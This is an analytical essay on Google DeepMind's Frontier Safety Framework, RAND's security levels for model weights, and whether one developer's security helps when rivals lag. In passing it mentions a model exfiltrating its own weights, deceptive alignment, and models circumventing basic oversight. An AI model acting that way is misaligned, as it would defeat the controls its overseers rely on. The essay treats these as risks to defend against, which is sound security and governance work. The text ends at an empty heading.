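# Google DeepMind's call for industry-wide weight security and the collective-action problem

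## Model weights, security levels and the thresholds for automated AI research

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory, has published protocols since May 2024 for handling the most severe risks from its own models. Version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), recommends how well a company should guard a model against theft, given what the model can do. The strictest recommendations cover models that can speed up or take over AI research. Google says all of these recommendations do society little good unless every company at the frontier of the field follows them. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the first set of recommendations, it called this a collective-action problem, in which everyone gains if all contribute, but each has a reason to leave the contributing to others.

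Whether Google is right depends partly on what a thief gets by stealing a model's weights, what it takes to prevent the theft, and how close today's models are to the capabilities that worry Google.

### What a stolen copy is worth

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model's answers are good. The weights of a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) fill terabytes of files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model. Security specialists call the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's control exfiltration. An outside hacker or an employee could do this. In principle, the model itself could too, and Google lists this among the things its security should prevent.

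Google takes its security scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard reference on the subject, by the research organisation RAND. RAND concentrates on weights because they contain the results of the expensive computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that go into a model. Someone who steals the weights gets those results without paying to develop them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since superseded.

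According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, about four to every three words), or roughly $7 per million words. RAND's own conversion, $0.0065 "per word", must mean per thousand words. The architecture, the fixed structure that the weights fit into, is harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorize it. A thief might also be able to work it out from the weights.

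Running a stolen model is easier than using it for AI research, but a terabyte-scale model still needs servers full of specialised chips and engineers who know how to operate them. The weights also don't include the software that surrounds the model in a chatbot or coding agent, such as tools, search and memory. A thief who wants answers to dangerous questions can do without most of that software, but one who wants to do AI research needs most of it, as well as computing power for experiments.

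Google's reason for securing model weights is that a stolen copy may let someone remove every safeguard and use any dangerous capabilities the model has. Some safeguards are checks on the running model, including monitoring, detection of attempts to trick the model, identity verification, and account suspension. These run on the developer's machines, so a thief gets the model without them. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but further training can remove it.

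A developer cannot recall a leaked copy of a model's weights. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. RAND cites press reports about a language model from Meta and one from the French company Mistral.

Weights are also the part of an AI system that a company has the best chance of protecting. The files are enormous, which makes copying them slower and easier to notice, and most employees who use a model never need to read the raw numbers. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and know-how behind the models, which are harder to protect because they can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance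 about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company with perfectly secure weights could still lose much of its lead if its techniques leaked.

The follow-up keeps the 2024 scale for weights and adds a parallel scale for insights. It has companies meet an appropriate level for their weights first, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them. RAND revised the 2024 report only once, in June 2024, to add acknowledgements, correct formatting and extend an appendix.

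### RAND's attackers and the levels meant to stop them

RAND sorts attackers' operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind each one. It then defines a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, as the protection a system needs to stop operations of that class. The budgets below are upper limits for one operation.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation |
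|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
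| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's definitions are worded more weakly at the higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL4 system can likely thwart only most standard state operations. For SL5, RAND requires only that one could plausibly claim such protection. In 2024, it judged that no company could reach SL5 yet.

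The word "most" matters at SL4 because RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 operations of that class in a year. Suppose a defence stops 95% of them and one state makes twenty independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and a state will not spend all its capacity on one company, but meeting a security level does not guarantee protection against a patient attacker.

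RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies, to decide which defences belong at which security level. It listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in, and had experts score from 1 to 5 how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. It then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the method it defends against.

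### From SL2 to SL4

SL2 means applying good ordinary security practice everywhere. A company at SL2 keeps weights on servers and off laptops, manages its encryption keys centrally, requires hardware security keys for sensitive access, logs that access, tracks every copy of the weights on its network and hires outsiders to review its defences. RAND's experts largely agreed on these measures. However, SL2 does not cover insiders, which RAND counts among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

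SL3 closes this gap by requiring the company to stop trusting its own staff and devices. RAND assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected access, whether as an employee, through a software flaw nobody else knows about, or from having studied the system longer than its builders did. Fewer people may therefore access the weights, and only through a restricted software interface that makes copying hard. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company also runs an insider-threat programme, sets decoys for intruders, hires an elite outside team to attack it, and maintains two independent layers of defence in case one fails.

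With SL4 the opponent is a state, and software alone no longer counts as trustworthy. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a company can be solid at SL3 and have no defence against them at all. RAND's measures for SL4 include:

- isolated storage for the weights, with specialised hardware at every external interface
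- confidential computing, a technique that keeps data protected inside the processor even while the processor works on it
- limits, built into the hardware, on how fast data can leave the system
- four independent layers of defence
- vetting of investors, and a rule that preventing leaks comes before other goals of the organisation

The speed limit takes advantage of the files' large size. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to transfer out, while a text answer to a customer takes no noticeable time. But RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it was extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it would fail to stop theft and would badly hamper legitimate use.

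They disagreed about SL4 and SL5 more generally. Their views ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. It is therefore much clearer what SL4 means than how to achieve it. RAND does state plainly that SL4 requires far larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it.

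Google adopts the goals of RAND's security levels but not the lists of measures. It uses "security level 3" to mean controls generally aligned with what RAND's SL3 should achieve. In a footnote, it excludes RAND's concrete benchmarks and quotes RAND's statement that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. This is a fair use of the report, but it means that a recommendation of SL3 specifies the kind of attacker to defend against without specifying how. That makes it hard for an outsider to check whether a developer has followed the recommendation.

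### The two AI-research thresholds

Google's Framework sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took countermeasures. Google recommends a security level for each. Two of the thresholds concern AI research.

A model reaches the **acceleration threshold** when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. Google recommends SL3 for models at this threshold.

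A model reaches the **automation threshold** when it can fully do the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. Google recommends security level 4 (SL4) for models that reach this threshold.

The automation threshold describes what a model can do, so Google could in principle test for it before anyone uses the model that way, whereas the acceleration threshold describes something that has already happened. Google also does not quantify "substantially" in the acceleration definition. A company that waited for the acceleration threshold before strengthening its security would be protecting a model that had already sped up the field. Google therefore sets earlier "alert thresholds", which should flag a model before it gets that far. It also allows itself to use evidence about its own pace of research alongside formal tests, because it reasons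 that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

Both thresholds address the risk that a thief could use a stolen model to build better ones. Google argues that a hostile group with an accelerating model could develop more powerful systems and other dangerous capabilities, and that the theft could do lasting damage to society's ability to adapt to AI and govern it. A group with an automating model and adequate computing power could quickly get far beyond every other capability in the Framework. Google calls this potentially catastrophic if no effective defence exists, and concludes that such models need exceptional security even if it substantially hinders innovation.

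Google recommends only SL3 for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". In a large laboratory, a model works alongside the internal codebase, the tools that launch and score experiments, the chips they run on, and the researchers who decide what to try next. A thief who takes the weights gets only one component of that system. If the weights account for only part of the speed-up, protecting them prevents only part of the harm, which makes a very expensive level of protection harder to justify.

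That is reasonable, but it depends on the workflows being hard to reproduce. Much of a workflow is code, which is smaller than the weights and lives on more machines, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that this sort of know-how leaks more easily than weights do. A capable model could also help a thief rebuild the missing parts. At the automation threshold the argument no longer holds, since a model that can replace any capabilities team at Google can presumably replace the team that builds the workflows. Google does not state this reasoning, but it drops the discount at that threshold. The thief then mainly lacks computing power.

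RAND's SL3, the level Google recommends for the acceleration threshold, does not aim to stop states. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) sets out the company's main threat models for AI research, which include malicious groups building dangerous capabilities more easily, a destabilising gap between countries or firms, and progress too fast for institutions to follow. The report notes that most of these involve well-resourced actors. States have the most resources, so the recommended level leaves out some of the thieves best placed to use what they steal. Google chose it knowingly, weighing the risk against the cost, so SL3 should not be read as its estimate of what would keep such a model safe. Google describes its recommended levels as minimums that its own security may commonly exceed. It also concedes that RAND did not design the scale for this kind of risk,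 and says it uses the scale as the best reference available.

### Why misuse gets a lower level

Google recommends Security Level 2+ for its misuse thresholds. To protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, this level adds measures to SL2 such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams, isolated environments for untrusted inputs and round-the-clock incident response. The level is new in version 3.1, and frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, counts it as one of the update's two main changes.

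Google's reasons vary with the danger. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to mount a theft at the OC3 level. But a group with more resources could steal the weights and publish them, making them available to everyone. Google describes leaks as highly damaging, but its argument for stopping at 2+ considers only how likely the people with fewer resources are to steal the weights themselves. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that states might want the model and relies on automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage. For large-scale manipulation, which it treats as exploratory, it expects harm to build slowly enough for society to respond.

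In each case, something outside the laboratory reduces the damage from a theft. Google finds much less outside protection once a model can do AI research, so it recommends a higher security level.

The step from SL2+ to SL3 is relatively small, since both levels are meant to protect against insiders and capable criminals. At SL3, Google says it may add protection against any one person acting alone, more hardened infrastructure and stronger barriers to moving data out. The step to SL4 is larger because it is meant to protect against states and involves isolating the weights.

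### Where Google's models stand

Google, which assesses its own models, reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the company's critical capability levels. The model beat the earlier Gemini 2.5 models on RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks, with clear gains on two tasks, a scaling-law experiment and the optimisation of training code. Its total score remained "substantially below" the alert threshold for AI research, which is set lower than the critical capability levels themselves.

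That result is almost a year old, and a benchmark score is at best indirect evidence about a threshold defined by the real pace of AI progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, covers the successor, Gemini 4 Argon. The blogger thezvi, who went through the report's 217 pages, notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the summary of the frontier safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds", but he concludes that Argon raises no major alarm.

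Google applies the label "cannot rule out" when its evidence, with a safety margin for the limits of its tests, is not enough to exclude the possibility that a model has reached a threshold. It then applies matching mitigations. The label can be temporary. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a 2025 model, had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but concluded after further analysis that it had not.

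## What Google DeepMind has said, version by version

Google did not start out with the collective-action argument. The first version of the Framework, from May 2024, contains nothing about what other developers do. Google added the argument in February 2025 and has reworded it since. Passages that sound alike turn out to make four different claims:

- a factual claim: one developer's security does less for society if other developers' security is weaker
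- a call to others: every frontier developer should adopt the recommended levels
- a condition: whether Google adopts them may depend on whether others do
- a test of adequacy, or matching clause: Google may count a model's security as good enough if it is as good as the security on comparable models

A developer can take any of these positions without the others. It could believe that its security achieves little alone and still pay for it, or call for common standards and promise to meet them even if others don't. The condition concerns whether Google follows its own protocols at all, whereas the matching clause applies only once a particular model has reached a threshold and somebody has to decide whether its security is adequate.

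The table shows where each claim appears in the four versions and in Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the blog post that announced version 2.0.

| | Factual claim | Call to others | Condition | Matching clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, May 2024 | None | None | None | None |
| Version 2.0, February 2025 | Social value "significantly reduced"; effective only "if all relevant organizations" give similar protection | "recommendations for the industry collectively"; the whole field must take on SL4 | Google's adoption "may depend" on others | None |
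| Blog post, February 2025 | Social value "significantly reduced" | All should work towards "common industry standards" | None | None |
| Version 3.0, September 2025 | Both wordings kept | Levels that the field "should apply"; SL4 sentence kept | Removed | Security may be adequate if it can "match or exceed" that of similar models |
| Version 3.1, April 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | None | Kept, with "mitigations already in place" added |

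In late July 2026, the list of versions on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* web page still ended with 3.1.

### The promise in version 1.0

In the first version, Google wrote that it would pause further development or deployment, or add protocols such as more precise tests, if a model neared a dangerous capability before its security was ready. The aim was to keep any model from reaching a critical capability level "without appropriate security mitigations". This plan did not depend on what rivals did.

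The promise was loose because Google had not decided what "appropriate" meant. It described five levels of security, from ordinary industry practice up to a level at which people generally cannot access the weights and specialised hardware makes it hard for even well-funded attackers to find a way in. Google compared its top level to roughly level 5 in an earlier RAND working paper, which is higher than any level Google recommends now. But it put off assigning these levels to thresholds. Google DeepMind (2024) called the Framework exploratory when announcing it and expected it to change significantly.

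Google also weakened its language about stopping. In version 2.0, it wrote that its response "may involve" a hold if the available safeguards were not sufficient. In version 3.0, it no longer mentioned a hold and instead listed criteria that a model must meet before Google deems its risk acceptable for further development or deployment. Presumably Google would hold a model that fails these criteria, but it does not say so.

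### A reservation that the blog post left out

Version 2.0 was the first to recommend a security level for each threshold and the first to include statements about other developers. Google called the safety of frontier AI a "global public good", an economist's term for a benefit that people everywhere share whether or not they helped to pay for it. It said that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly. It presented these safeguards as recommendations to the industry collectively, and added in the same sentence that its own adoption of the Framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

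Taken literally, that condition made not only Google's security but also its testing for dangerous capabilities and its reviews before release depend on other companies. The argument about stolen weights does not justify stopping tests on a model because a rival doesn't test its own. The sentence is best read as reserving Google's right to change course, since "may" commits it to nothing and Google did not say how many rivals would have to fall short, or by how much.

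Google repeated the factual claim in the misuse section, just above the table of thresholds, saying that the recommended levels would be "of limited social utility" unless the entire frontier field applied them. At the time, Google treated the danger from AI research as a form of misuse and listed both research thresholds in that table, so the caveat applied to them.

The automation threshold is also the only one with a sentence of its own. Google recommends SL4 there, "but" emphasises that the frontier field as a whole must take this on. This could be a demand on everybody, Google included, or it could limit the recommendation, so that Google recommends SL4 for the field acting together and makes no promise about acting alone. The word "but" fits the second reading better, and the condition in version 2.0's overview supported it. Google has since deleted that condition and kept the sentence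 about SL4, so the sentence's meaning is now less certain.

In version 2.0, Google applied this reasoning to both theft and deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. It wrote that mitigating deceptive alignment effectively also requires safeguards on every system that reaches critical capabilities.

In the blog post, Google DeepMind called security a shared responsibility of all leading developers, warned that the necessary security would take time to build, and urged everyone to speed up work on common standards. It did not mention that Google's own adoption might depend on what the others did, so someone who read only the post would think Google was asking its rivals to join it in something it had already decided to do.

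### "Significantly reduced" and "only if all"

Google DeepMind has made the factual claim in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker is that the social value of a safeguard is "significantly reduced" if others do not apply it. The stronger is that Google's adoption would protect society effectively "only if all" relevant organisations provide similar protection. The blog post contains only the weaker form, while every version of the Framework since 2.0 has contained both, in consecutive sentences.

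Suppose five companies have models that are equally good at AI research, and only one of them secures its weights well. Under the weaker wording, that company's security gives society some protection, though less than if the other four did the same. Under the stronger wording, it gives no effective protection, because a thief can steal a model from one of the others.

The two are compatible if "effective" means that the field as a whole meets some standard of safety. One company's efforts could then reduce the risk even if the field doesn't meet that standard. Google's phrase "limited social utility" suggests this reading, since limited value is still some value. But Google doesn't define "effective" or say who the "relevant organizations" are, and it has never estimated how much value is lost when others lag.

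The two wordings lead to different conclusions. If security that one company adopts alone has reduced but real value, Google has some reason to strengthen its own whatever its rivals do, though it still has to weigh that value against the cost. A rival's failure justifies spending nothing only if the stronger wording is right and partial protection is close to worthless. Google does not argue for that in the Framework. The nearest it comes is a parenthetical remark, added in version 3.0, that higher security has limited marginal benefit when comparable public models have weaker security. Even the weaker claim depends on facts about thieves and their alternatives that Google does not discuss.

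### From a condition to a test

In version 3.0, Google removed the condition from the overview, along with the phrase about recommendations for the industry collectively. It now wrote that the safeguards are "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole" and kept the "only if all" wording. Anyone comparing only the two overviews would conclude that Google had become more committed in the seven months between them.

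However, the dependence on other developers had moved into a new list of criteria for accepting a model's risk. A model that has reached a research threshold meets the security criterion if its weights have the recommended level of protection, or if Google "otherwise" assesses their security as adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds that of "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". The model also meets the criterion if Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The same wording applies to the misuse thresholds.

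This change partly tightens the framework. Version 2.0 had recommended levels and response plans but didn't explicitly list what a model had to satisfy. Version 3.0 does, and its security criterion applies to further development as well as release, so it is broader than the criterion for deployment safeguards. But the sentence that sets the security criterion also lets Google meet it without reaching the level it recommends. The old condition was a vague warning that Google might not follow its protocols. Under the matching clause, Google can fall short of SL4 because its rivals do and still be following its protocols.

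In version 3.0, Google also changed its example of when it might adjust a recommended level. Both versions allow for an adjustment if Google's understanding of the risks changes. The example in version 2.0 was a model no more capable than widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". That is a reasonable ground for relaxing the level, because if similar models have been available for some time and nobody has come to serious harm, the capability is probably less dangerous than Google feared.

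In version 3.0, Google replaced those harmless models with publicly available models "that have weaker security applied". Rivals' weak security is now the reason for lowering the level, whether or not their models have done harm. Suppose a thief stole a research-automating model from a careless developer and caused a disaster with it. Under the old example, the disaster would have counted against lowering the level for similar models, but under the new one the developer's weak security would still count in favour of lowering it.

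Google also moved the two research thresholds from the misuse table into their own section. The "limited social utility" caveat stayed in the misuse section. It still covers AI research because a footnote to the research thresholds says that the same caveats apply, but a reader who goes straight to the research section has to follow that footnote to find it.

The announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), presented a new threshold for manipulation, an expanded approach to misaligned models and a more detailed risk assessment process. It mentioned explicit decisions about acceptable risk, but not the matching clause or the collective-action problem that Google DeepMind had raised publicly in February.

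### The edits in version 3.1

Version 3.1 repeats the overview's statement about other developers without any change of substance. Google also made two small edits to the acceptance criteria. Version 3.0 had introduced the list with "if, for example", which allowed Google to accept a model on grounds that weren't listed. One of the edits deleted "for example", so the list now reads as complete.

It also added a few words to the matching clause, which now refers to an assessment "based on mitigations already in place". The natural reading is that Google would not need to add security when a model crosses the threshold if its existing security is already as good as what others have.

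The first edit tightens the criteria less than it seems to. Google closed the outer list, but one item in it still has "e.g." before the matching clause, so matching is only one example of how Google might "otherwise assess" its security as adequate.

For the misuse thresholds, one factor Google considers when it judges its deployment safeguards, such as monitoring and refusals, is the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. For the research thresholds, it leaves that factor out of the deployment criteria but keeps it for security. The distinction makes sense because a criminal whom one model refuses can go to another, but if Google's own model sabotages Google's research, it makes no difference how other companies monitor theirs. By keeping the comparison for weight security, Google treats stolen models as substitutes for each other, as it does with models that a criminal can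 use openly.

### A Gemini model at the automation threshold

Suppose a future Gemini model reaches the automation threshold. Other developers protect comparable models at SL2, and Google protects its own at SL3, one level below what it recommends. This case is hypothetical. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, let alone full automation.

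Google would have to settle the security question before developing the model further. Under the text of version 3.1, it could judge the security acceptable in any of these ways:

1. Google raises the protection to SL4, as it recommends.
2. Google invokes the matching clause. Its SL3 exceeds the SL2 of comparable models, so it need not add anything. SL2 would also have been enough.
3. Google finds SL3 adequate on some other ground. The "e.g." leaves room for this, and Google does not specify what the ground would have to be.
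4. Google lowers the recommended level itself, because comparable public models have weaker security. The model then meets the new recommendation.
5. Google decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, in which case there is nothing left to keep secret.

Publication is hard to imagine at this threshold, since Google says unrestricted access to such a model could be catastrophic. The option appears because Google uses the same wording for every threshold.

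The matching clause is the obvious route in this example, but it requires comparable models. If Gemini were the first to reach the threshold, no other model would have similar capabilities, and Google would have to argue from similar "risk profiles", a term it doesn't define. The clause is therefore more useful to Google when it is behind its rivals than when it is ahead. Google also could no longer use the clause to justify SL3 if all its rivals moved up to SL4.

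The clause also doesn't specify which security level Google has to match when its rivals differ. If one were at SL4 and three were at SL2, Google could compare itself with the best, the most common or the worst. Nor does the clause require the other models to belong to other companies. Google specifies a "non-Google" model in a passage on deployment safeguards, but here it writes only "other models", so another Google model with the same protection would literally qualify, though Google presumably doesn't mean that.

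The caveat about lowering the recommendation concerns only models that are "publicly available", and Google does not say what that covers. If it means open-weight models, which anyone can download, a thief has little reason to steal an equivalent from Google. If it also means models that the public can use through an app or a paid service, the thief still has to break in somewhere to get the weights. The matching clause has no such restriction, so a model that a rival uses only internally could count, provided that Google knew how well the rival protected it.

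The text does not require Google to choose an easier option than SL4. But Google says it may decide on specific measures only when a model reaches a threshold, based on the threats at that time. This is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's own warning that strong security takes time to build. If Google had not prepared for SL4, the recommended option, well in advance, it would not have SL4 ready when needed and would have to either pause or choose an option that requires no new security.

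### Who makes the judgment

Commentators have paid more attention to who applies the Framework than to the wording about other developers. In its review of version 3.1, frontierrisk welcomes the higher security level for misuse and considers the update an improvement overall. Its main criticism is that Google still relies on its own judgment with little external accountability. The new governance section does not specify who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google says it may involve outside experts "as needed", but not when or how.

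The review doesn't discuss the matching clause, but the criticism applies especially strongly to it. Every route in the Gemini example except reaching SL4 starts with an assessment by Google, and matching also requires Google to assess its competitors' security. Google used to be more specific about who would be responsible. In version 2.0, it named three internal councils as examples of the bodies that would review and approve its response when a model reached an alert threshold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 refer only to "the appropriate governance function" and similar bodies.

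Outsiders might also never learn which route Google had taken. In version 3.1, Google aims to share information with governments if a model at a critical capability level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. If Google had already judged its security adequate by comparison with rivals, it could consistently regard the risk as mitigated. Google does not promise to disclose its use of the matching clause.

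thezvi makes a more general complaint in his review of the Argon report. He sees AI companies moving towards holistic assessments, in which they run a variety of tests and then decide how the result looks. In his view this works if a company has a strong safety culture and keeps to the spirit of its rules, and fails completely if its leaders only want to appear safe. He finds the practical decisions of the three major laboratories reasonable so far, "but no one is willing to commit to anything". He is writing about risk assessment in general, though a clause that measures adequacy by what competitors do is a good example of what he has in mind.

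Google may need the clause long before a model automates AI research. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels", lower thresholds meant to catch significant but not severe harm. One of them concerns a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight. Google recommends no security level for this threshold. Instead, it assesses whether security is adequate, and its first example of adequate security is again existing measures that match or exceed those on similar models. In a passage of the October report that thezvi quotes, Google says it cannot rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without mitigations, is approaching this threshold.

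## Why one developer's security may protect society little

Google does not set out step by step why weak security at one company should lower the social value of strong security at another. The pieces are in its Framework, though, in the remarks about comparable models and about what a thief could do with a stolen one. They add up to this argument:

1. A stolen model gives the thief the dangerous capability.
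2. Models from different developers are near substitutes, so a thief gains about as much from one as from another.
3. Some developers protect their models poorly.
4. An attacker who fails at one developer can turn to another.
5. Therefore, extra security at one developer barely lowers the total risk.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold completely, but each holds only partly. Outsiders also have few ways to check how well most developers protect their models. "Barely" is vague too, but simple arithmetic makes it more precise.

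### Five developers, one improvement

Suppose, for illustration, that five developers have equally capable models and that each faces a 30% chance per year that somebody steals its weights. Suppose also that the thefts are independent and that a single theft does all the damage. The chance that all five get through the year safely is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, which leaves society with an 83% chance of at least one theft.

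One developer now improves its security enough to cut its own chance of theft to 3%. The chance of at least one theft somewhere falls from 83% to 77%, a drop of 6.5 percentage points. If the other four had already been at 3%, the same improvement would have cut the total chance from 38% to 14%, a drop of 24 points.

In general, if n developers have yearly theft chances p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the chance of at least one theft is

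1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

and if the first developer lowers its own chance from p₁ to q₁, the total falls by

(p₁ − q₁) × (1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) … (1 − pₙ).

The gain to society from one developer's better security is the reduction in that developer's own risk of theft, multiplied by the chance that thieves fail everywhere else. The better security helps only in a year when every other developer's security holds, because otherwise a thief has an equivalent model anyway.

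The chance that thieves fail at all four other developers is 24% if each has a 30% yearly chance of theft, and 89% if each has a 3% chance. So the improvement has just over a quarter of the value it would have in a well-protected field. The weaker of Google's two wordings, "significantly reduced", is a fair description of this. But if a theft could be catastrophic, cutting its yearly chance by 6.5 percentage points is still a large benefit.

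The result depends heavily on the number of developers. With only one rival, still at 30%, the same improvement would gain society 19 points, but with nine such rivals it would gain about one.

If the five developers improve one after another, the total falls from 83% to 77%, 68%, 55%, 38% and finally 14%. Each improvement lowers the total by more than the one before it, and the last lowers it by almost four times as much as the first. How much a developer achieves by going first therefore depends on whether others follow, which also affects its incentives.

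### Attackers who pick their targets

The formula applies to several unrelated attackers, or to one attacker who tries all five developers regardless of whether earlier attempts succeed. Other attack patterns give different results. The table compares three patterns when one developer's risk falls from 30% to 3%.

| Attacker's behaviour | Chance of theft if the other four stay at 30% | Chance of theft if the other four are at 3% |
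|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts on all five | 83% → 77% (gain of 6.5 points) | 38% → 14% (gain of 24 points) |
| One attempt, on the weakest developer | 30% → 30% (no gain) | 30% → 3% (gain of 27 points) |
| One attempt, on a developer picked at random | 30% → 24.6% (gain of 5.4 points) | 8.4% → 3% (gain of 5.4 points) |

If an attacker always finds the least secure developer, Google's stronger wording, "only if all", is literally true. Society gains nothing from better security at some companies until the last company improves, and then it gets the whole benefit. Economists call a shared benefit like this a weakest-link good, because the contributor who does least sets the level for everyone.

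If an attacker picks a developer at random and tries only once, the value of one developer's security improvement doesn't depend on how secure the others are. The same is true if the attacker wants one particular developer's model and gives up if the theft fails. Google's claim therefore depends on attackers trying several developers or looking for the weakest one.

RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 serious operations a year, so such a state could probably attack all five companies. It could also probe them all and then concentrate on the one that looks weakest, although it might judge wrongly.

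Thefts may also have a common cause, since AI companies buy many of the same chips and run much of the same software. Suppose one hidden flaw accounts for the whole 30% risk at all five companies. If only one company fixes the flaw, it protects itself but makes society no safer, because an attacker who knows about the flaw can still get into the other four. Shared weaknesses therefore bring the result closer to the weakest-link case, even if attackers don't seek out the weakest company.

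### A developer with a lead

While one developer is months ahead of everyone else and alone has a model that can automate AI research, a thief who wants that capability can steal it only from that developer. Cutting the developer's annual risk of theft from 30% to 3% then lowers society's risk by the same 27 percentage points, however badly other companies protect their weaker models.

Leads are usually shorter than a year. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, a thief has a 16% chance of stealing the model during a six-month lead, and the better security reduces this to 1.5%. During a two-month lead, it lowers the chance of theft by about 5 percentage points, nearly as much as a full year of the same security does among five equal companies. Attackers would probably also concentrate on the leader, which makes its security even more valuable.

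Judging by released models, the largest companies have only short leads over one another. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. In its May 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The margins of error overlap, and all four models came out within about nine weeks. A thief who wanted a generally capable model that spring had little reason to prefer one of the four over the others.

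However, a company can use a much better model internally before releasing it, including for AI research, which needs no customers. Even a short lead could also be decisive. If a thief with a model that automates AI research could advance as quickly as Google fears, the thief might complete that advance before a second company had an equivalent model to steal. The lead-time objection is therefore most serious at the automation threshold, which is also where Google insists most firmly that the whole field must act.

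A model that is somewhat behind may lack the dangerous skill altogether. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an example from tests by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and told it to build attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes on the target machine, while the most capable US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the US models completed 28.5.

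Those results are preliminary and cover only hacking, and nobody has published a similar comparison for automating AI research. They do show that models should count as "comparable" only if they perform similarly at the dangerous task. In July 2026, Kimi K3 would not have been an adequate substitute for an attacker who wanted the best available hacking model.

### More than one thief

In the five-company example, a single theft does all the damage. But a second thief may add to the harm, and one company's security would then protect society more than it does in the example.

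In the extreme case, every theft by a new group adds the same amount of harm. Five developers that each have a 30% chance of theft per year suffer 1.5 thefts a year on average. If one of them lowers its chance to 3%, the average falls to 1.23, a reduction of 0.27. If the other four are already at 3%, the same improvement lowers the average from 0.42 to 0.15, also a reduction of 0.27. The improvement therefore has the same social value however secure the other developers are.

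In a less extreme case, a different group steals each model, and each group that succeeds has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. When the other four developers each have a 30% yearly chance of theft, one developer's improvement lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe from 14.1% to 11.7%, or 2.4 points. When the others are at 3%, it lowers the chance from 4.2% to 1.5%, or 2.7 points. The improvement therefore keeps about 90% of its value when the other developers are poorly protected, compared with 27% when every theft is certain to cause a catastrophe.

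The closer a single theft comes to causing all the harm, the more the value of one developer's security depends on its rivals' security. One theft is enough if the thief publishes the weights, since everyone then has them. It may also be enough at the automation threshold, where a single group with plenty of computing power could pull far ahead.

At the acceleration threshold, a stolen model is more likely to add to the risk than to determine it. Google writes that theft raises the chance that someone will run a highly capable model without adequate control and oversight. Each additional group that does so increases the chance that something goes wrong. Rivals' lapses should therefore matter less for an accelerating model than for an automating one.

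### Thieves with little money or few chips

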